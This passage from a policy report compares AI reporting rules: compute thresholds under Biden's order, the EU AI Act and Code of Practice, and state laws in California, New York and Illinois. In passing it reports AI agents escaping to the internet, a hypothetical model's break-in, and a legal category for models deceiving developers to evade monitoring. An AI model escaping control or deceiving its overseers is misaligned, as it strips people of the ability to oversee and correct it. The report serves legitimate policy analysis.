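| All parameters active | 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 10^12 | a further 1.5 × 10^12 | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |
| A twentieth of parameters active | 5 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 4.5 × 10^24 | No |
| DNA model | 10^10 | 2 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^23 | Yes, over 10^23 |

The model in the second row would have been a hard case because the order and the proposed rule were worded differently. The order counted all the compute used to train a model, which puts this one over the threshold. The proposal covered any "training run" above 10^26 operations, and although it treated reinforcement learning as training, it did not make clear whether two stages counted as one run. A developer could have argued that it had done two runs, each under the threshold. Neither text settled whether to count the operations used to write the practice answers,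 or those a larger model used to produce training data for a smaller one.

Large computing clusters are hard to hide. A cluster at the order's capacity threshold would need roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard for training at the time. It would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full theoretical speed, or in a month at 40 per cent of that speed. Chip makers, power companies and cloud providers all know about a project of this size. An official could therefore compare a company's notices with its hardware, but could not tell from the hardware how the company had divided its work among models.

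### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

The case for compute also assumes that the most capable models take the most compute. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that weaken this assumption. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from social media that the count includes reinforcement learning. If the order were still in force, Anthropic might therefore have owed no report on several of the year's most capable models.

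"Most" allows for exceptions, and a reader who replied to backslashN pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded the threshold. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because of its hacking ability, so if Mythos was over 10^26, the threshold would have covered the Claude model that officials most needed to hear about.

The proposed rule might also have covered Claude models below the compute threshold. Under its text, a company that notified officials of one large training run or cluster would have to answer questions about its dual-use foundation models, and the definition of those models included no compute threshold. The introduction to the proposal describes a narrower aim, so a company might have resisted this broader reading. But under that reading, whether Anthropic had ever crossed the threshold would matter more than how many Claude models fell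 below it.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high, which is evidence against the claim that outsiders can verify the figure. When a developer does not publish its compute, researchers estimate it from details such as the hardware and how long it ran, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. About half of the notable models in the database it uses have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. Officials with a legal right to ask for the figure would know more than outside researchers, but they would depend on the company's own count.

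A developer uses far more computing power in total than it uses to train any one model, because much of it goes on serving customers and running experiments. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. A trigger based on all the compute a company controls would easily cover Anthropic. The order's threshold for computing clusters came close to this, but it applied to whoever acquired, developed or possessed the machines, and developers often rent theirs.

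### Better methods and a fixed line

Anthropic could stay under the reporting threshold because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would have taken about 5 × 10^23 three years later. If the rate were threefold, the figure would be about 4 × 10^24. These are averages over many tasks, and the computing power needed for any one dangerous ability may have fallen faster or more slowly.

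The Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised the same worry about California's law, which uses the 10^26 threshold. It noted that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below that threshold, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. That finding concerns weak safeguards more than dangerous abilities. The federal proposal would not have covered DeepSeek for another reason, since it applied only to American companies and people, and to others located in the United States.

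Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has risen about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that pace, a developer's training compute would grow from 10^25 to 10^26 in about nineteen months. The highest estimate in its data, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10^26, more than nine times the order's reporting threshold. Two rivals could therefore sell models that do much the same work while only one of them had to report.

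As training becomes more efficient, officials would have to lower the threshold, perhaps a hundredfold, to keep covering the abilities that training with 10^26 operations produced in 2023. They would then receive reports on hundreds of models. Keeping the group small would instead require raising the threshold as developers use more computing power. The Commerce Department seems to have had raising it in mind, since it wrote that updates might limit the number of companies covered.

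One alternative is to measure what the compute achieved. Kaplan's article is mainly about pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies use it to set limits on their own progress. A better training method lowers the loss without more compute, so a trigger based on loss would account for efficiency gains. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which now gives models much of their coding skill, and before training a developer can only forecast the loss. Outsiders would also find it harder to check than a building full of chips.

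### The defence of compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler answered many of these objections in advance in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and would not use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. They would use it as an initial filter to pick out models for notification and closer study, then let test results guide what happens next. They also think regulators should update the threshold and add other measures to it over time.

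This is a good answer to the complaint that a compute threshold covers harmless models. The developer of a large but harmless model would spend some hours on paperwork, and officials would set the answers aside. It also helps with smaller, cheaper models that copy older abilities. Officials who want early warning mostly need to hear about the first model that can do something dangerous, and they should already know about the danger by the time a small model can do the same.

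The defence is weaker for models that the filter misses, because officials never see their test results. Anthropic's figures are a problem for the defence because some of the models below the threshold were advancing the frontier. A filter based on either compute or a developer's own test results would miss fewer of these models, but it would lose some of the early notice that made compute attractive.

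The order made the Commerce Department responsible for regularly updating the technical conditions for reporting. In its September 2024 proposal, the department kept the 10^26-operation threshold for models and changed only the definition of a cluster, raising the required network speed and dropping the condition that all the machines sit in one data centre. The order was revoked four months later.

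## The European Union's AI Act, with documents for the regulator and power to demand more

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its strictest duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Their developers must announce them, file a long risk report and quickly report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later, which it exercises through its AI Office. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

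### Two tiers

The lower tier contains all general-purpose models. As a rough test, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. *Article 53* requires developers of these models to write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model openly, including its weights, don't have to write the documentation or inform those businesses unless the model is in the upper tier.

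The upper tier contains models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the European market and could spread widely. The definition covers harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, as well as to public security, so it is much broader than national-security risk.

A model belongs in the upper tier if tests and benchmarks show that it has "high-impact capabilities". Under *Article 51*, the Commission presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

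Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of the annex, lists what the Commission must consider. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, and how many people and businesses use the model. A model is presumed to have high impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The European Commission explains in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a less advanced model may still pose systemic risk through its reach or through the software that others build around it.

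Designation lets the Commission deal with models that become powerful on little compute. If the invented model that used a twentieth of its parameters at a time proved as capable as models above the compute threshold, the Commission could designate it. In principle, its developer should already have notified the Commission, since high-impact capabilities trigger that duty even below the threshold. But without a number to check, a developer can more easily conclude that its model doesn't qualify.

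A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold belongs in the lower tier. It must send its arguments with the notification and show that, "exceptionally", the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the case must rest on what the model can do. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model no more capable than those of two years earlier might succeed, but one that relied on good safeguards probably would not. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the upper tier. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

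### From notification to release

*Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for the upper tier, or of learning that it will. *Recital 112* (Mishcon de Reya), in the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the early notice on the grounds that developers plan their training runs well ahead. If Heron's developer settled its plans on 15 October, the AI Office would hear by 29 October, more than three months before training began.

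The Act states the upper tier's other duties broadly. Developers must test their models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* shows. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and its hardware against attack, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer can demonstrate compliance by following the Code or by other adequate means.

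*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two main filings in its chapter on safety and security. The first is the company's safety framework, which the company must send unredacted to the AI Office within five business days of its approval. The framework describes the company's risk tiers, the safeguards planned for each, and when the company expects to build a model that reaches a higher tier than any it has now. For Heron, the AI Office would receive the framework by early December. The forecast could alert officials to a dangerous ability months before anyone can test for it.

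The other is a Model Report, due by the time the model goes on the market. In it the developer must:

- justify its view that the risks are acceptable, and name the conditions under which that view would no longer hold
- give all test results that bear on systemic risk, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- describe its safeguards, their limitations, and its security measures
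- explain how it has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models
- outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months
- report anything that changes the wider risk, such as a training technique that makes distributed training much more efficient

The random samples are a particularly good idea because a company that chooses its own examples can make a weak result look strong. The duty to describe internal use covers much of what Charnock and colleagues wanted companies to disclose. Developers must update the report when something materially undermines it, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

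The report's main weakness is its timing. Heron's developer learned in early June that the model could find unknown software flaws. The AI Office might first read about this ability on 15 September, the day customers got the model, or in early October if the Office let the developer file an interim report first. Defenders would lose most or all of the fourteen weeks that O'Brien and colleagues' scheme would have given them. Officials would know that Heron existed and could ask for test results in the summer, but the Code does not require the developer to volunteer them.

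American developers may also have to withhold information from their Model Reports. The Code lets a company redact a report where its own country's national-security laws require it. If the US government classified the results of a model test related to nuclear weapons, the AI Office might not see them, although they are some of the information it would most want.

### Deadlines for incidents

Signatories must send a first report within a set number of days of learning that their model was, or probably was, involved in a serious incident.

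| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company has done about it. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after that. Heron's break-in of 12 July would probably count as a serious breach, so a company that noticed it immediately would have to report it by 17 July.

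The November filter fault is less clear. If nobody was harmed, it was a near miss, and near misses have no deadline of their own. The developer would have to update its Model Report within "a reasonable amount of time" and send the update within five business days of approving it.

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, whereas no American law clearly required a report. A warning about the agents that reached the internet in late May would have been more useful. But under the Code, OpenAI could have treated that incident as a near miss and mentioned it in a later update, perhaps after the breach.

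### Requests, tests and fines

The AI Office has to ask for much of what it can learn. The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Annex XI* lists the technical documentation that developers must keep ready. For every general-purpose model, this covers the architecture, the number of parameters, the sources of the training data, and the compute and energy used. For the upper tier, developers also document their test methods and results and how they attacked the model to find its flaws. Signatories must keep such records for at least ten years after release.

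*Article 91* lets the Commission demand these documents and any further information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may talk to the developer first. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf.

Article 92 goes much further than Biden's order. It lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, though the Office must first consult the board of member states' representatives. The Office can test any general-purpose model if documents are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, and can test an upper-tier model to investigate systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model through the interface that programmers use or by other means, including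 access to source code.

Developers do not need permission to release a model in Europe and can start selling it the same day they file the Model Report. But the European Commission can later require them to reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model, according to its AI Act help site. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million.

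### What the public sees and what Article 78 protects

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| List of models with systemic risk | Everyone, apart from trade secrets |
| Summary of training content | Everyone |
| Guidance on a model's abilities and limits | Businesses that build on it |
| Safety framework and Model Report | AI Office in full; the public may get a summary |
| Notification, technical documentation and incident reports | AI Office, and national authorities in some cases |

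Signatories must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company that judges publication unnecessary could therefore publish nothing, even if it gives the AI Office hundreds of pages.

The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 78* requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and national-security interests when handling the information they receive. They may request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risk and using their powers, and they must protect the data with effective cybersecurity and delete them when no longer needed. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement with them that guarantees adequate secrecy. Officials may still issue warnings, so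 confidentiality shouldn't stop them from telling hospitals, for example, about a dangerous software flaw.

These protections make supervision harder. Officials who delete a filing cannot compare it with later ones, although they could ask the developer for its copy. Companies may also exaggerate what is secret, and a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade-secret claims as a real challenge for enforcement. Exaggerated claims affect the public more than the AI Office, which can read secrets in confidence.

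One remedy is to let an authority decide what the public may see. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) draws on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*. In that credit-scoring case, the EU's highest court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests. Applying this rule to the summaries of training content would stop a company from being the only judge of its own claims.

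### Who signed the Code

Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign in the summer of 2025. Google signed but warned, among other things, that requirements that exposed trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

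Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some merit, since the Act mentions neither random samples nor a five-day deadline. But refusing to sign exempts Meta only from the Code. It must still report serious incidents without undue delay and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and it may have to answer more questions than a signatory would.

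### Enforcement since August 2026

Before its formal powers began in August, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discussed risk assessments with developers and asked for improvements. It said it would still prefer these dialogues after August and planned to use its formal powers where they failed.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers in the upper tier, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked what access they gave outside evaluators, how they responded to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release.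 Some leading developers received no request because officials had already been in close contact with them. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Many had published only thin summaries of their training data, or none. A developer that ignores a first request receives a second, and can be fined if it ignores that too. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or forced one to open a model for testing.

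The AI Office has also launched a channel for whistleblowers. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the office if they think the model's developer has broken the rules, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes. An engineer at OpenAI who saw the message board in May 2026 could now report it to the office, even if managers had decided it was not an incident.

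In 2026, a simplification package called the AI Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not change the 10^25 threshold, the notification duty, or the powers to demand information and test models.

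### Burden, staffing and leaks

In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years because the rules were complex and unclear. The complaint is weak for the largest developers, but stronger for a company whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train but is not near the frontier. The chairs who led the drafting wrote, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had designed the chapter for only about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models might soon cross the threshold, and urged the Commission to raise it, take capabilities into account, or let developers contest their classification quickly. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but had not done so by late July 2026. For now, smaller companies may file less detailed reports,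 and developers have lighter duties for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

The chairs were more worried that the AI Office would have too few people to read what it received. They wanted 100 staff in its safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall, and recommended that it copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which seeks out technical experts and pays them well above normal government rates. They also observed that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier. A later report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

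Outside experts can make up part of the shortage. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office appointed Professor Abate, who specialises in the safety and control of AI-enabled systems, as its lead scientific adviser. In November 2026 it announced a workshop on embedded evaluators, independent experts who get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, staff and records. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks who would qualify, what they should see and how much a developer could redact. Such evaluators could notice things that a test under Article 92 would miss, such as staff ignoring an alert. The AI Office would still need officials who understand the evaluators' findings and can decide what to do.

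Leaks are a more serious worry in Europe than under the American rule because developers file more information. A Model Report may describe a new architecture and the company's plans for the next six months, which would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. The Code limits the risk by asking only for high-level descriptions, letting companies file through a secure channel, and not requiring them to hand over model weights. Article 78 requires officials to have good security but cannot guarantee that they will.

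### Models that stay out of Europe

Developers can also avoid the rules by not selling in Europe. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its next models that handled images as well as text from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute at the time was over using Europeans' personal data for training, which falls under privacy law, so the case is weak evidence that the AI Act's disclosure rules lead developers to withhold models. Most leading developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which suggests that access to the European market is usually worth the work of complying.

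A model withheld from the EU market would still be a problem for the AI Office. Criminals could use a model sold only in America to attack a hospital in Lyon, and the office might have received no report on that model.

Models that a company never releases raise a similar difficulty. The Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before release, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the rules can apply when a company uses a model internally for work that is essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" might be covered if its work was essential to providing Claude to European customers, but probably not if researchers only experimented with it.

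## California, New York and Illinois, with tiers set by company size and two versions of the record

California, New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations, but they reserve most duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those developers publish some documents about their models and send others to the state in confidence. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's and Illinois's follow on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will not require safety frameworks or audits until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, so a large developer could hardly avoid all three.

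### From a veto to three similar laws

After Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill that would have required outside audits, he asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summed up their approach as "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies decide how to manage the risks because they have most of the technical knowledge. They disclose their evidence, and public bodies check it. The experts had reservations about generic thresholds based on a developer's size and preferred training compute, combined with other measures.

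In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law. Large developers would publish a safety framework and a system card for each model. They could redact trade secrets, but lying about following the framework would be illegal. Anthropic's example thresholds for "large" were yearly revenue of about $100 million or yearly spending of about $1 billion on research and capital investment. Two days later Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the vetoed bill, expanded the narrower SB 53 along similar lines. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the working group's recommendations.

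An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft of Wiener's bill with a $100 million revenue threshold and yearly audits from 2030. The version Newsom signed in September had a $500 million threshold and no audits.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment noted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the text with one close to California's. They removed the ban on risky releases and, according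 to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the provisions for outside audits and whistleblower protections. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that includes audits.

### Who meets both tests

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any companies that control it or that it controls.

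The laws count operations from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Biden's order and the proposed rule had left open whether to include them. The hypothetical model that passed 10^26 operations only after reinforcement learning would be a frontier model in all three states. The definition still doesn't mention the operations a larger model uses to generate training data for a smaller one.

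Four invented developers show how the tests combine under California's law.

| Developer | Largest training run | Last year's revenue | What it owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Everything |
| Start-up with $5 billion from investors and no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | A short report at release; incident reports |
| Established company with efficient methods | 6 × 10^25 | $20 billion | Nothing |
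| Maker of DNA models | 1.2 × 10^23 | $600 million | Nothing |

The start-up has duties, but the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. If it hid a serious incident, it would break the law without risking a fine under it. The maker of DNA models would have had to report under Biden's order, which set a lower threshold for biology. The state laws have no such threshold, and a model that handles only DNA is probably not general enough to be covered anyway.

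The full set of duties applies only to a developer that meets both tests, and one that fails either test is exempt from most of them. Anthropic proposed that meeting either of its two measures of size would be enough, which would have covered the start-up once it spent $1 billion in a year.

The extent of a developer's duties depends on its revenue, but the duties apply only to individual models above the compute threshold. Kaplan's figures from December 2026 put most of that year's Claude models below 10^26 operations. Anthropic could therefore leave those models out of its state filings, even if a larger model makes it a large frontier developer. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but do not require it.

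California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update these definitions. Only the legislature can change them.

### What the public can read

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, which are listed in AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The topics include how the developer decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally might get around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

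"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The European definition of systemic risk is much wider.

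Within those ten topics, the developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, but it must do what it has published. John Bailey, who compares the three laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that a developer can limit its obligations by promising little. In its September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the bill set no standards for the disclosures. New York's wording is a little firmer. Its frameworks must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each topic, while California's must describe how the developer "approaches" it.

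The other public document is the transparency report, due by the day a new model reaches customers. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. In Heron's case, the public would be able to read these summaries on 15 September, the day customers got the model.

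### What only the state receives

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, but developers in California can choose another "reasonable schedule", while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to a different one. Officials could learn about a model before its release from these summaries or from a report of an incident during internal use. Heron's developer might first mention the model on 30 June, four weeks after staff began to use it.

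Officials may not learn much from an assessment, because the laws do not say what it must contain and the state receives only a summary. Researchers have since tried to specify what assessments should cover. A developer could leave out Heron's skill at finding software flaws if it did not regard that skill as a catastrophic risk.

Developers of every size must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

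- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

In California, New York and Illinois, deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading American model, the developer would not have to file an incident report with any of the three states unless death, injury or catastrophic damage followed. Under the EU's Code, it would have to report the theft within five days.

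Heron's break-in of 12 July injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. No state would require a report unless Heron also deceived its developer, but the AI Office would probably have to be told by 17 July. The same definition is why a California official could tell legislators that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold. One could argue that OpenAI's escaped agents belonged in the fourth category, but only by showing that they deceived the company rather than simply slipping past it.

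When an incident qualifies, the report can be very short. In all three states, the form covers the date of the incident, why it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

The deadlines for reporting an incident differ in both length and starting point. In California a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident, while in New York and Illinois it has 72 hours from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Suppose staff find strong evidence of an incident on 1 March and confirm it on 20 March. In New York and Illinois the report would be due by 4 March. In California the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, and report as late as 4 April. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority,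 such as the police, within 24 hours.

### Redaction and public-records requests

When a developer publishes its framework or transparency report, it may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

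This creates two versions of the record. SB 53 requires a developer to keep the unredacted framework but not to send it to anyone, though the attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit. The AI Office, by contrast, receives the full framework. New York may come closer to the European arrangement, because its new office can write rules that require developers to submit their frameworks.

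No official checks the redactions beforehand. A company that removed an awkward test result and called it a trade secret would face a penalty only if someone found out and the attorney general sued. In Illinois, auditors will read the unredacted documents, which partly addresses this problem.

Filings that do reach the state need an exemption to stay confidential, because public-records laws let anyone request documents that officials hold. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries, and California and Illinois also exempt reports from employees. California's constitution requires legislators to justify such limits, and they wrote that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The bill amending New York's law (New York State Senate, 2026) cites the wrong section when it exempts the internal-use summaries, and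 a journalist might try to use the error to obtain them.

Officials may share some of these records with each other even though the records are exempt from public requests. California's emergency office and attorney general may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government after they "strongly consider" the danger to trade secrets and security. That clause does not mention internal-use summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. If a summary described a new hacking ability, the California official who read it would have no express authority to send it to the federal cybersecurity agency. Illinois has the same gap, but New York's office may forward both incident reports and summaries.

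The public will get an anonymous digest of incidents once a year, but so few companies train models above 10^26 operations that readers could often guess which one had the incident.

### Offices, audits and penalties

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; the attorney general also receives incident reports |
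| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Yearly |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First public digest of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

In California and Illinois, filings go to agencies that normally deal with fires, floods and other disasters. Those agencies know how to raise an alarm, but probably not how to judge a test of a model's hacking skills. California's office has hired someone who had helped write the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, so it has at least one person who knows the subject. New York chose its financial regulator, which is used to supervising companies continuously and handling their secrets.

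New York's office also has more room to correct the law's weaknesses, because it can adopt new reporting requirements, including rules on what developers must disclose after an incident. New York and Illinois will both charge large developers the cost of running the system, which might help their offices avoid some of the staffing problems that worry the AI Office's advisers.

The two states also require registration. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current statement of its name, addresses, main owners and contact people. This is weaker than a licence, because neither law provides for refusing a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Registration will give officials a list of the companies they supervise and a contact at each. None of the three states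 has gained a right to test a model.

The Illinois audits are the first that any US law requires of large frontier developers, according to Wilson Sonsini. Each year the developer must hire an auditor who has the necessary expertise and no financial interest in the company, and whose pay does not depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied, where it departed from the rules, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

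Such an auditor would have better terms than METR and Redwood Research had when they examined the Hugging Face breach and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. A framework must explain how the company responds to incidents, so an Illinois auditor could check whether staff followed it when they let the test continue. The auditor would not judge whether the framework was adequate. Officials may ask for the audit report, but the developer can redact their copy too. Yet the act also exempts unredacted audit reports from public requests, which suggests its drafters may have expected officials to hold some.

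In each state only the attorney general can seek the main penalties. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, a fine of $1 million is 0.005 per cent of a year's sales, while the European Commission can impose 3 per cent. Such a developer could easily afford to pay the fine rather than disclose, though repeated violations would add up, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity and forces a company to hand over documents.

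### California's first year

Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance. That has mostly been true so far. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work independently for long periods. SB 53 makes the wording of such promises a legal question, which also gives companies a reason to word them loosely.

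The public has learned almost nothing from the confidential filings. Their contents are exempt from public records requests, and the first annual summary is not due until January 2027. In August, more than seven months after the law took effect, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

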